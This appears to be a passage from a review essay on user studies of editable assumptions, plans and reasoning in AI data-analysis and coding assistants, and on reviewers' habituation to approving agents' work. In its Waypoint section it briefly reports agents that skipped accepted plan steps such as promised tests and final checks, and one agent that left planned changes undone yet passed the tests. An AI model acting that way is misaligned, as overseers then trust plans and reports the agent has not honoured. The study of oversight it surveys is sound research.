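Participants needed the fewest hints with Stepwise, but the differences in hints and time were not statistically significant. Only a much larger experiment could show whether the difference in hints was more than chance. The times are also rough because participants had to think aloud, and there were too few failures to compare.

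The success rate was high partly because the experimenter checked participants' answers and gave hints. In 31 of the 108 attempts, participants said they had finished while at least one problem remained. In ordinary work, nobody would have given them a hint, and the wrong answer could have gone into a report. The participants were experienced analysts who knew they were supposed to look for mistakes, so less alert users might well miss more.

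This still seems to be a problem. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026), participants with access to a language model completed 32 of 43 tasks, but 9 of the 32 solutions were wrong. They also answered 24 comprehension questions and got 10 wrong, so some of them had finished without fully understanding the query.

### What participants felt

In a questionnaire after using each system, participants reported feeling more in control with Stepwise and Phasewise than with chat, and finding it easier to step in when the AI was doing something wrong. They also found verification easier, though that result only just met the researchers' threshold for significance. The systems did not differ significantly in how easy participants found steering or the tasks, or in how successful they felt.

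These ratings show that people liked having ways to intervene, not that the interventions worked better. Kazemitabaar and colleagues make the same distinction and say future work should measure actual control. One participant felt "less need for validation" with Stepwise after inspecting each step. That is reasonable if the inspections were thorough, but someone who feels this way could also skip a final check that would have caught a mistake.

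Phasewise overwhelmed participants significantly more than chat did. It showed every relevant column with its assumptions and statistics before producing any result, and some participants found much of this irrelevant. But seven participants liked having the statistics and assumptions together, and one used them as the designers intended. In the drama task, this participant opened the statistics for the genre column, noticed "Unknown" among the values and changed the assumption to deal with it.

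### What participants did besides editing assumptions

The paper does not report how many assumptions participants edited or how many wrong ones they corrected, so it gives no estimate of *q*, the chance that a user who sees a wrong assumption will correct it. It does describe the other ways participants checked and changed the analysis.

With all three systems, participants relied mainly on reading the code and inspecting the tables and variables it produced. One said that "you still have to read all the code and understand what it's doing". Everyone inspected variables, for example to see whether an operation had worked. This was harder when the code overwrote a table or calculated the final answer in one step, because that left no intermediate result to inspect. Some participants then asked the AI for code that was easier to check. One edited the plan to add a step displaying a couple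 of groups, which they could then verify by hand.

The most popular extra feature in Stepwise and Phasewise was the side query, a question about the data asked in the side panel. Participants ran 82 side queries, and everyone ran at least one. In about three-quarters of them, participants were trying to understand the data and its limitations, and 14 produced charts. One participant plotted a column to choose a better threshold for removing outliers. Side queries often helped participants edit assumptions, since they added what they learned about the data to the list or the plan.

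Participants also asked 26 questions about the code. One asked about the `fillna()` function and discovered that the code was replacing missing values with the word "Unknown", which they did not want. The list of assumptions might not have mentioned this choice, but anyone who understood the code could see it.

For small changes, participants generally preferred to edit the code. In the task about US companies, one participant selected a line that kept only rows where the location was exactly "US" and asked the AI to accept any location containing "US". This is the same kind of mistake as the Nivea filter. Correcting the code directly can be quicker than finding the right assumption and regenerating the code, but in these systems it leaves the written assumption unchanged. A few participants avoided editing code because they hadn't written it or feared making it inconsistent.

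Many users wanted to see a result before steering the AI. One wanted to "see the result first and then trim it". Another expected errors in the code even when the plan looked reasonable, so approving the plan seemed to give little assurance. Others found the assumptions or plan too vague to judge, because these didn't explain how the AI would handle or calculate something. Kazemitabaar and colleagues suggest that an assistant could first attempt the whole task, then let users steer its work in detail. That would suit these users, provided they didn't simply accept the first plausible result.

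### Why some participants preferred chat

Five participants said they sometimes preferred to steer by writing prompts. One found it hard to see how changing an assumption in Phasewise would affect the output, but said of chat, "I know exactly how writing a prompt is going to affect it". This person also disliked having to go through several stages in Phasewise before seeing a result.

Another participant knew what the AI should consider but worried about expressing it in "a nice and structured manner". In chat, they could leave the AI to work it out. A third deliberately wrote vague prompts to see how much the AI would understand. Chat let these users phrase requests more freely, but the AI had to guess more details.

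Familiarity may explain part of the preference. In the evaluation of *Co-FactChecker* (2026), a system that revises a model's reasoning trace in response to feedback, one participant expected a new reply each time, as in chat, and took a couple of rounds to realise that the existing trace was changing. Another saw the system misinterpret their feedback, make the wrong edits and continue in a direction that was hard to correct. An assistant that edits its reasoning in place should therefore show what has changed and let users undo it.

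Chat also frustrated participants because they could not edit its code. One copied a line into a prompt, changed it there and asked the AI to put it back in the code. Several also disliked being unable to change the displayed assumptions.

### What the comparison isolates

The chat tool also listed assumptions, as bullet points paired with actions, then immediately wrote and ran code for the whole task. Users could read the list but not change it. The experiment therefore compares editable assumptions with fixed ones, though the tools also differed in several other ways.

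| Feature | Chat | Stepwise | Phasewise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions on screen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Editable assumptions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pause before writing code | No | At every step | After the assumptions and after the plan |
| Editable code | No | Yes | Yes |
| Side queries and questions about code | No | Yes | Yes |
| Column statistics beside the assumptions | No | No | Yes |
| Inspection of variables | Yes | Yes | Yes |

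The higher ratings for control could come from any feature that chat lacked. Participants often mentioned being able to edit code, so that alone might explain the ratings. To isolate the effect of editing assumptions, the researchers would have needed to compare Stepwise with a version that differed only in that users couldn't edit the assumptions.

The results also can't show whether displaying assumptions helps, because every participant saw them in all three systems. If the list in the chat tool helped people find mistakes, it would have reduced the other two systems' advantage. An ordinary chat tool that shows only code and an answer might have done worse.

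One participant's comments suggest that being able to edit assumptions affects how people read them. When the assumptions were fixed, this person tended to "just go with it as opposed to being critical", but being able to change them encouraged the participant to question them. If other users react similarly, an edit control could be useful even when they leave most assumptions alone. However, this is one person's account of their own behaviour, and the researchers did not measure how carefully people read fixed and editable lists.

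The tasks also limit the findings. The assistant was certain to make mistakes on every task, whereas a user of a current assistant may see many correct analyses before a wrong one. The researchers also supplied the requests and explained the data, so the experiment doesn't show how people would manage with unfamiliar data or their own requests. Newer models would probably solve some of these tasks unaided, so the experiment is better evidence of how people check an assistant's mistakes than of how often assistants make them.

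A later study of data analysis did find a difference in speed. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, added a second agent that organises a data-science agent's log into stages, flags suspicious steps and lets users revise a step by dragging it into the chat. Each of the 15 participants used one of three set-ups. MUSE users took 17 minutes on average, 35% less than one of the other groups and 9% less than the other. With so few people in each group, one or two unusually fast workers could account for the smaller difference. MUSE users also felt more confident in their results, though this doesn't show that the results were right.

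Chen and colleagues had first observed and interviewed seven data scientists. Three did not inspect every intermediate step and relied on the tool unless its output seemed wrong. This saves time when errors are obvious, but users who work this way would miss the Nivea mistake.

### Ratings of editable reasoning

Pang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of layout in their study of Hippo, which turns a model's reasoning into an editable tree. Participants could also edit the reasoning in the comparison system, but it appeared there as ordinary text. The two systems therefore differed mainly in Hippo's tree and clarifying questions.

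Sixteen people used both versions to think through everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take over the finances of ageing parents who want to stay independent. They then rated their experience from 1 to 7. The table gives six of the nine average ratings.

| Rating | Editable text | Hippo |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 |
| Awareness of its assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 |
| Confidence in the decision | 5.06 | 6.06 |
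| Satisfaction with the response | 5.50 | 6.06 |
| Caution when reading the response | 3.56 | 4.31 |
| Willingness to use the system in future | 4.00 | 5.25 |

The first three differences were statistically significant and the last three were not. The result for confidence was borderline, and one such result among nine ratings could easily arise by chance.

The study did not measure performance, because the dilemmas have no agreed right answer. Participants rated their own awareness of the assumptions. Nobody asked them to name the assumptions, or planted a wrong one to see if they would find it. A person could feel aware of the assumptions after reading several and still overlook an important one.

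Participants rarely edited the reasoning unless Hippo asked them a question, but all answered questions, and all regenerated or added something in the tree. With the editable text, only four people typed in their own experiences or opinions. The others deleted text or made no edits. One participant said, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start". An assistant that needs the user's input on a particular assumption should therefore ask for it, since users may rarely use an edit button without being prompted.

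Questions also had drawbacks. One participant felt that a model that needed to confirm so much could not be very good. In a later case study, a neuroscientist asked Hippo how the brain consolidates memories, and Hippo stopped to ask for help with a mechanism that the model was "a bit fuzzy on". The neuroscientist did not want to explain it. The model could have looked this up, so its uncertainty was a poor reason to interrupt the user.

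After answering questions in Hippo, seven participants felt more cautious about the final response, seven felt less cautious and two felt no different. One of the less cautious participants trusted the response to reflect their feedback because they had already worked through the reasoning. This trust could be misplaced if the model failed to apply an edit or the user missed an assumption.

CogInstrument, which draws a graph of the user's own reasoning, received even better ratings. Wang and colleagues had 12 experienced users of language models plan trips or personal goals with CogInstrument and with a chat tool, both using GPT-5.3. Partway through each ten-minute task, the researcher introduced three conflicting constraints, so participants had to revise their plans.

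On a 17-item questionnaire, participants gave CogInstrument an average rating of 5.80 out of 7, compared with 3.34 for chat. The largest difference was in how well they could see that the system's responses were based on their own reasons. The researchers wrote the questionnaire for this study, and several items cover things the graph was built to show, such as dependencies between ideas, so an ordinary chat tool was bound to score poorly on them.

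More general measures were less favourable. Scores on a standard usability questionnaire showed no difference between the systems, although the paper's discussion says that usability increased. Overall workload did not differ significantly either, but participants found CogInstrument more mentally demanding. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra effort went into useful thinking about the plan. They did not measure plan quality, so they could not test whether this effort led to better plans.

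In the logs, people used the graph in different ways. Some began by writing messages, then edited individual ideas or links once the graph had taken shape. One participant resolved a conflict by changing a link from "constraint" to "support", and felt that the system then understood the request better. Others kept mostly to text and used the graph to check whether the model was still following their priorities. A structured view can therefore be useful to people who rarely edit it, as long as they can correct the assistant in some other way.

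### Finding errors in a model's reasoning

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured whether presenting reasoning differently helps people find mistakes. They had 125 students check solutions to school mathematics problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats. Nine contained a mistake inserted for the experiment, and one was correct. The students had to judge whether each solution was correct and identify any faulty step.

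| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty steps identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text with highlights, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Users were better at judging solutions and identifying the faulty step with each of the three interactive formats than with ordinary text. They were not significantly faster with any of them in direct comparisons with ordinary text. The paper prints the same test statistic for the overall differences in judgement, identification and time, which is almost certainly a mistake, so the separate comparisons with ordinary text are more reliable.

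The scores for judging solutions are hard to interpret because nine out of ten solutions were wrong. A student who called every solution incorrect would have scored 90%, better than any of the four groups. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from students being more suspicious. The scores for identifying the faulty step are more convincing, since a suspicious student would still have to pick the right step.

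The students also preferred the interactive formats, so ratings and performance agree in this study. It is less clear which feature helped, because all three interactive formats put the problem beside the solution, summarised the important numbers and gave each variable its own colour, while the ordinary text did none of these. These formats did not differ significantly from one another, so the results don't show that an assistant should draw a graph.

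Students could move through the reasoning but not edit it. They had everything they needed to find the mistakes, because the problem was on the screen and the mathematics was easy for them. Mistakes are harder to find in the Nivea task, because the user has to know about the sub-brands or look for them in the data. The study is most relevant to assumptions that users can check against evidence shown nearby, such as a column's values.

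*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested six layouts of GPT-5's reasoning with 50 participants. People preferred layouts that began with a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step text. With the layouts they preferred, they more often mistook correct reasoning for wrong, and they often had high trust and little willingness to check.

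Lim and colleagues could add errors to the factual questions in only two of the structured layouts. Only those two layouts' combined results include such items, so the comparison between layouts was not entirely even. The results don't necessarily contradict those of Zhou and colleagues, who gave students the same underlying steps with better ways to navigate them, whereas Lim and colleagues' layouts changed how the model organised its reasoning. For example, when a plan and its execution appear separately, the reader has to compare the two.

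Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, let participants correct the reasoning, which neither of the previous two experiments did. His system divides a solution into self-contained steps, each with its goal, premises and result. Users can click on a statement to see what it depends on. If they correct a step, the model keeps the earlier steps and regenerates the later ones.

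Of the 80 online participants in the final sample, 37 used the structured version and 43 saw ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Each checked four solutions to school mathematics problems, two right and two wrong. If they thought a solution was wrong, they explained the mistake and the model tried again.

| Result | Structured steps | Ordinary reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use, out of 7 | 6.09 | 5.69 |
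| Usefulness, out of 7 | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Detected mistakes that participants got the model to correct | 36% | 60% |

Users rated the structured version significantly higher than ordinary reasoning for ease of use and usefulness. Its users averaged lower at both judging solutions and getting mistakes corrected, though neither difference was significant. In judging solutions, neither group did much better than the 50% they would have scored by calling every solution correct.

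The last row covers only the participants who recognised at least one wrong solution. It leaves out 24 of the 37 people with structured steps and 19 of the 43 with ordinary reasoning, who never recognised one. More than half of all participants therefore never got as far as making a useful correction, so a better way to regenerate the later steps could not have helped them.

The structured solutions were about three times as long as the ordinary ones because each step repeated the context needed to understand it. Schröppel suggests that the extra reading may have cancelled out the benefit of the structure. An assistant could avoid some of this repetition by keeping each assumption to one line and showing the supporting evidence only when the user opens it.

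## What developers did with editable decisions and plans

In two studies from 2026, developers worked with editable decisions or plans while adding features to existing programs. Kasibatla and colleagues compared Aporia, which asks yes-or-no questions about the design, with Claude Code. Felder and colleagues compared Waypoint, which sets out a plan's assumptions and decisions for review, with the plan modes of Claude Code and Codex. With both tools, developers told the assistant more about what they wanted, and the finished code more often did what they had described or requested. But they rarely edited existing text, and neither study measured how many of the assistant's wrong assumptions they caught.

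### Comparing what people said their code did with what it did

The Aporia study had 14 participants: six professional software engineers and eight students. All used AI agents at least a few times a week. Each participant added one feature with Aporia and another with Claude Code, with 25 minutes for each feature. The researchers varied the order of the tools, and both ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

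Both features were for the conference website in the earlier Aporia example. One was the task from that example, restricting who could see each part of a paper's record. The other gave organisers a filtered and ranked list of eligible reviewers instead of making them type in a username. Both requests left many choices open, such as whether authors can read the reviews before the conference decides on their paper.

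These choices have no single right answer, so the researchers could not score the code against an answer key. Without looking at the code or the website, participants described the policies their code enforced, and the researchers turned each description into a grid. For the first feature, the grid had a row for each kind of information, such as the PDF or the reviewers' names, and a column for each kind of user. The researchers then filled in a second grid from the code and compared the two cell by cell.

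One participant wrote that unrelated users "can see nothing", but the code let them open the PDF, so that cell was a mismatch. When the code had a policy that the description left out, the researchers recorded it as not described. For example, one participant never mentioned how the list ranked reviewers, and the code sorted them alphabetically.

| Average per participant | Aporia | Claude Code |
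|---|---|---|
| Policies described | 10.9 | 10.4 |
| Described policies that conflicted with the code | 4.7% | 12.1% |
| Policies in the code that the participant did not describe | 1.7 | 2.6 |

The percentages correspond to roughly 7 mismatches across all participants with Aporia and 18 with Claude Code. The paper's abstract describes the difference as fivefold, but the raw percentages differ by a factor of about 2.6. The fivefold figure comes from a statistical model that adjusts for the feature and the order of the tasks. The model has no term for individual participants, so it treats each policy as independent evidence, even though one misunderstanding can produce several mismatches. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than the published interval of a 45% to 92% reduction suggests.

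Kasibatla and colleagues interpret the result as showing that participants understood the code more accurately. It could also mean that the code more closely matched what participants wanted. In the PDF example, the participant may have remembered the intended policy correctly while the code failed to follow it. Aporia runs each decision's tests during implementation, which could prevent such faults without teaching the participant anything about the code. The user benefits either way, but a builder can't tell from this measure whether the questions or the tests made the difference.

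The policies that participants did not describe are the closest thing in the study to assumptions the user never saw. There were fewer such policies with Aporia, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Participants also rated their confidence that the code matched their intent, once at the start of the survey and again after describing their decisions and policies. The two ratings were closely related when participants used Aporia (a correlation of 0.70), but not significantly related when they used Claude Code (0.26). Seven participants voiced doubts while describing what they had built with Claude Code, and one said, "I was not careful enough to approve the plan". The researchers saw no such doubts with Aporia.

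They take this as a sign that Aporia users had already thought their decisions through. But someone who answered the questions without much thought could be just as steady in their confidence. With only 14 people, the gap between the two correlations could also be due to chance.

### Many more decisions, but few revisions

Participants made about three times as many decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code, and 13.5 times as many in response to the tool's questions. For Aporia, the researchers counted every question a participant answered and every decision a participant added unprompted. For Claude Code, they split participants' messages into decisions of a similar size, which they acknowledge was partly subjective. The 13.5 ratio mostly reflects how often Aporia asks questions, since Claude Code seldom asked any. The overall ratio is more informative because participants could have typed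 the same decisions into Claude Code but usually didn't.

Nine participants said Aporia raised points they had not thought of, and one estimated that they would otherwise have missed at least five. Another participant had assumed that the administrators reviewed all the papers, but realised while working through the questions that anyone could be a reviewer, whether or not they were an administrator. A list of the assistant's assumptions might not have exposed the user's wrong assumption.

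The number of decisions doesn't show how much thought participants gave them. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes on the assistant for some of them". The same person added a rule to exclude reviewers who had mentored or funded a paper's authors, although the program had no data on mentoring or funding. Another would normally have rejected a limit of three reviewers per paper, but accepted it after Aporia pointed to existing code that imposed one. Following the code may have been sensible, but the change shows that evidence placed beside a question can affect what users say they want.

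Only three participants changed a decision after recording it. Two reversed an answer within seconds because they had misunderstood something, and the third added a caveat to a decision about the administrators' pages. Even so, participants rated the list of decisions higher than any other feature, at 4.4 out of 5, and ten said it helped them keep track. They mainly read the list. One participant checked it for conflicting decisions, and another reread it while waiting for the code.

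The tests were less popular, with a rating of 3.3. Eleven of the 14 participants said they did not always engage with either assistant's tests. One called Aporia's tests "very useful" but added, "I didn't really use them". Participants mostly checked the feature by trying it on the website. Five used Aporia's tests to decide what to try, and one of them read the names of the test suites aloud before opening the page to check. A clear link between a decision and its tests can therefore help users who never read the test code, though a test may still not capture its decision correctly.

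Aporia did not significantly change how demanding participants found the work. Several complained about waiting for it or about too many panels on the screen, and some didn't know when they had answered enough questions to start implementation. Two preferred the simpler flow of Claude Code.

### What developers asked for when reviewing plans

The 16 participants in the Waypoint study ranged from students to senior developers, and 14 of them used AI coding assistants every day. They planned two features for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager they had never worked on. One was a trash folder for restoring deleted bookmarks. The other let users arrange the bookmarks in a list by hand and pin some to the top.

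Each participant planned two features, one with Waypoint and one with an agent's own plan mode. Half used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5, and half used Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. Participants stopped once they accepted a plan. Agents then wrote the code without human help, and participants never saw it.

Reviewing and revising the plan took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes with the ordinary plan modes, including the time the agent spent on revisions. Participants sent the plan back for changes 21 times in each condition, so the extra time did not come from more rounds of revision.

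To compare comments in Waypoint with chat messages, the researchers split both into interventions. An intervention was one request, question, change or approval that the agent could handle separately, so a message with three requests counted as three interventions.

| Purpose of the intervention | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for tests, acceptance criteria or evidence | 20 | 6 |
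| Correct or add required behaviour | 15 | 7 |
| Constrain how the agent builds the feature | 6 | 7 |
| Ask for clarification | 17 | 11 |
| Ask for more detail | 8 | 3 |
| Change how the plan is presented | 7 | 12 |
| Direct the agent or the session | 2 | 8 |
| Approve part of the plan | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 83 | 54 |

With the ordinary plan modes, more than a third of the interventions were about presentation or managing the session. Waypoint users made fewer of these interventions and focused more on what the software should do and how the agent would prove that it worked. For example, one participant asked for the trash folder to keep bookmarks for 30 days and show how many days remained.

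Requests about tests and behaviour increased roughly in line with the extra time. Participants made such a request about once every eight minutes with Waypoint and about once every ten minutes with the ordinary plan modes. The layout may have prompted these requests directly, or it may have kept people reviewing for longer, giving them more time to think of them. A comparison with a fixed review time could help separate these effects.

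Many people still said little or nothing about a plan. Seven of the 32 sessions contained no coded intervention, and the paper does not report how many of these were in each condition. In those sessions, the participant may have read a good plan carefully or accepted it after a quick look.

### What reached the code

Agents implemented all 32 accepted plans in clean copies of the project, using the same model that had written the plan. The researchers then selected 51 of the participants' requests about behaviour, implementation choices or tests from the accepted plans. They checked the changed files, the agent's recorded actions and the test results to see whether the agent had carried out these requests.

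| Result | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Requests carried out | 31 of 33 | 11 of 18 |
| Implementations that passed every test of the ticket | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Implementations that caused a new failure in the project's tests | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Implementations that passed type checking | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Average number of test cases added | 7.6 | 3.3 |
| Average implementation time | 21.7 minutes | 15.0 minutes |
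| Average implementation cost | $4.15 | $3.29 |

The difference in requests carried out came mainly from requests about checking and process. With the ordinary plan modes, agents failed to carry out seven requests, six of which concerned planned tests, a final check or working in small increments. One participant had asked the agent to compare the finished work with every requirement in the ticket. The accepted plan included this comparison, but the agent never did it.

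The seventh request concerned the design of the code. A participant wanted to avoid changing 83 places in the program individually, so the plan introduced a shared module that those places would use. The agent wrote the module but connected only one place to it and handled the others separately.

Both failures with Waypoint concerned the software itself. In one, the agent wrote the server code for restoring something but left out the requested interface. In the other, it ordered a list using a method that the accepted plan had expressly ruled out. Waypoint therefore did not produce fewer failures of this kind, although its plans also contained more requests.

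Waypoint also gives the agent separate implementation instructions, which require it to work through the acceptance criteria and attach evidence to each one. These instructions may explain why it was more reliable about promised tests. If so, a team might get much of the benefit by adding similar instructions to an ordinary plan mode, without a new interface for reviewing plans. Felder and colleagues compared complete workflows, so their results can't show how much each part contributed.

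The agents marked 161 criteria as complete, with evidence attached, and left 49 for human judgement. Nobody in the study reviewed those 49, and participants never saw the evidence for the 161. The records could make later review easier, but the study doesn't show how well developers would use them to find mistakes.

Every implementation passed all the tests for its ticket, including 16 that agents produced without any plan. Either these features were easy for the agents or the tests were too narrow to reveal differences between the implementations. The tests covered the database and the server but not the screens users see. One implementation from an ordinary plan mode passed even though its code failed type checking and the agent had stopped after the server work, leaving out the planned web and mobile changes.

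On average, Waypoint added about 10 minutes to review and revision, and 7 minutes and 86 cents to implementation. The developer's time is probably the largest part of this. By the expected-loss rule, the ten extra minutes of review and revision are worthwhile only if they save more than ten minutes of later work on average. The study gives no estimate of that saving, because nobody had to fix or maintain the code. One participant said they would use Waypoint for a new feature but switch to the faster plan mode for a small bug fix, which seems reasonable.

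### Commenting and answering instead of editing

With both tools, users preferred to respond to the assistant and let it do the writing. Waypoint users left 56 comments on specific passages, changed acceptance criteria eight times and made one request that affected the whole plan, but they edited the plan's text directly only twice. The researchers' breakdown includes no outright rejections of an assumption or decision. Aporia users answered many questions but rarely went back to change an answer. Participants who tried Hippo, the editable reasoning tree by Pang and colleagues, also answered its questions but seldom made edits unless it asked one.

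Commenting requires less of the user than editing does. A developer who suspects that deleted bookmarks will still appear in search results can say so without knowing which sentences of the plan to change. The agent can then work out what else the change affects. Editing is quicker when the user knows the exact wording, such as when changing a retention period from 14 days to 30, but the developers in this study seldom made edits.

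A builder should therefore not judge an editable assumption by how often users type into it. In the Nivea task, a user might comment "what about Nivea Men?" beside the assumption about brand names. The assistant should treat this as an edit to the assumption. If it handles the comment as another chat message, the written assumption stays wrong.

Comments can work well if the agent acts on them. The accepted Waypoint plans reflected 73 of the 83 interventions. Another eight were questions that the agent answered without changing the plan, and the remaining two were about the session rather than the plan. The ordinary plan modes also handled most requests, and only two were missing from the accepted plans. Waypoint's main advantage here was that users found it easier to point to the passage they meant. They rated the ease of doing so at 4.71 out of 5 with Waypoint and 2.86 with the ordinary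 plan modes.

These counts don't measure how often users correct a wrong assumption that they see, which is the quantity *q* in the expected-loss rule. Neither study identified the wrong assumptions before participants reviewed them, so a session with few corrections could reflect a good plan or a careless review.

### Readier to let the agent run, but no better on the quiz

Participants were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan without further changes, with an average rating of 3.88 out of 5 compared with 3.38 for the ordinary plan modes. The difference was statistically significant, but it is weak evidence on its own because the researchers tested many questionnaire items separately. It is consistent with other answers, in which participants said they felt more in control and 14 of the 16 said Waypoint made them more confident about large or risky changes.

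Participants' scores on a three-question quiz, answered from memory, did not differ significantly between the tools, and neither did their ratings of how well they understood the plan. But when asked to choose one, 15 of the 16 said Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do.

Felder and colleagues offer a favourable interpretation, which they call "justified delegation". A developer can have good reasons to approve a plan without understanding the whole program, provided they can judge the plan's scope, its assumptions and the evidence for those assumptions. Two of the three quiz questions were about how the existing program worked, so the quiz mostly tested knowledge of the program rather than of the plan. Participants also felt better able to judge the plan's assumptions with Waypoint, and the agents later carried out more of what participants had requested.

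Such a short quiz could also have missed a real difference in understanding. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) used a more thorough one. In that study, 54 computing students built a small web game with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Each student then answered 12 questions about their own code, such as what a function was for or what would happen if it changed. Agent users completed the game more accurately but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the quiz. That is a large difference, and much easier to detect than any gain in understanding Waypoint may have added to an ordinary plan mode.

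The same experiment also gives a reason to distrust what people say about a tool, since a developer can like it and finish the work without understanding the result. Students preferred the agents for their speed and ease of use, even though they reported understanding their code less well. Balepur and colleagues found that students' success in building the game hardly predicted their quiz scores.

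This supports a sceptical reading of the Waypoint result, in which a well-organised plan and a chance to comment on it make people more confident whether or not the plan is good. A preliminary study, *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), found signs that having a model refine its plan could increase people's trust without making them judge plans more accurately.

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence from an experiment on everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. An assistant gave 180 people three recommendations each, after first asking half of them two questions about their preferences. Two of the three recommendations broke a requirement still on the screen. In one scenario, a person who needed a smart lock within a week might say they wanted to install it themselves. The faulty recommendation was a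 lock they could install themselves, but it would take two weeks to arrive.

| Result | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Answering questions made people more likely to accept both good and bad recommendations, so it did not help them tell the two apart. People who had answered questions accepted 60% of the recommendations with a fault in a part the questions had covered, and 43% of those with a fault elsewhere. They also felt the assistant understood them better, but their general trust in it did not change significantly. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people may have considered a topic settled once they discussed it, or may have looked less closely because the recommendation suited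 their preferences.

The experiment shows that involving people at the start can make them check less at the end, and the same could happen with Aporia or Waypoint. A programmer who has answered a question about hiding reviewers' names might assume the matter is settled and not check whether the PDF is protected. Developers reviewing code may be more careful than people choosing an apartment, though, and both tools add tests that the everyday assistant lacked.

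The Waypoint study doesn't show which reading is right. Participants never saw the finished code, so how reliably the agents later followed the plans can't have affected their readiness to proceed. Every implementation passed the ticket tests, so someone who approved every plan immediately would have done as well on those tests as someone who checked each assumption. If Waypoint helps people judge plans, they should be less ready to proceed when a plan contains a serious mistake. The study included no plans with known mistakes, so the higher rating shows only that developers were more willing to proceed.

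## Why users approve without checking, and what makes them look

Users often approve an assistant's plan after a quick look, sometimes for good reasons, such as expecting to inspect the code later or knowing that they can undo the change. But a wrong plan can look as convincing as a right one, and even people who check carefully miss many mistakes. One proposed remedy is a forcing question, which the user must answer before continuing, but the evidence that it works is limited.

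### Quick approvals in everyday work

Before building Waypoint, Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners about how they used plans written by coding agents. Six said they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them, or just approved them. One read at most a page before accepting. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could reverse the change or expected to inspect the result instead.

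Skimming either the plan or the code can be reasonable, because a careful check of the other can still catch a wrong assumption. One interviewee spent less than five minutes on a plan and then read the resulting code line by line. Another used the plan to pick out the important parts and barely reviewed the code. The danger is that someone skims the plan because they expect to review the code later, then skims the code because they have already approved the plan.

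Those who did read a plan often checked whether the agent had understood the request, not whether its proposal would work. Repeated confirmations also wore people down. One interviewee said they had learned to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes" instead of discussing the plan. Another estimated that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. The interviewees came mostly from large software companies and the researchers' own networks, so the counts don't show how common these habits are in general.

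Approval rates from real use are hard to interpret. Atlassian, which makes the issue tracker Jira, gave its engineers an agent called HULA that writes a plan and waits for the engineer to approve it before writing code. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit et al., 2024) reports that HULA produced plans for 527 of 663 Jira issues and that engineers approved 433 of those plans, or 82%.

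An approval rate alone doesn't show whether users checked the plans. An 82% rate could come from perfect reviewers if 82% of the plans were sound, or from reviewers who paid no attention, even if half the plans were faulty. Telling these cases apart requires an independent judgement of each plan.

For the engineers, approving a plan often seems to have meant "go ahead and try", with several later chances to stop. According to Atlassian's *Introducing HULA*, the agent generated code for 87% of the approved plans. A quarter reached a pull request, a proposed change that someone reviews before it joins the shared code, and engineers merged 59% of those. So roughly 55 to 65 of the 433 approved plans led to merged changes. Engineers may have abandoned some tasks or finished them by hand, so these figures don't show that the plans were bad.

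### How approval changes with experience

Reviewers may also check less as they get used to an agent. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews from seven months of 2025 by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents in public projects. From the earlier half of each person's reviews to the later half, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Most of the other reviews contained only comments. About half of the reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so.

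Approval of agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. In the same projects, approval of human pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient towards everyone. Smaller changes don't explain the rise either, because agents' pull requests stayed about the same size.

One explanation is that the agents got better. All the main agents were updated during the period, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality. They still favour habituation, partly because comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest, and those who approved more also tended to comment less. This is weak evidence, because a careful reviewer would also comment less on better code.

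The study's better argument is that approval followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date. If better agents explained the whole rise, the date should have mattered more. But each person's experience grows as the months pass, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate. The study therefore shows that approval rises with experience, but not how much of the rise is carelessness. It also concerns finished code, and people may treat plans differently.

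### Convincing plans with mistakes in them

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people, recruited online, worked through six everyday tasks with an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo. Everything ran in a simulation, so no money changed hands. The agent wrote a plan for each task, then turned each main step into one action. The researchers knew that three of the six plans were flawed.

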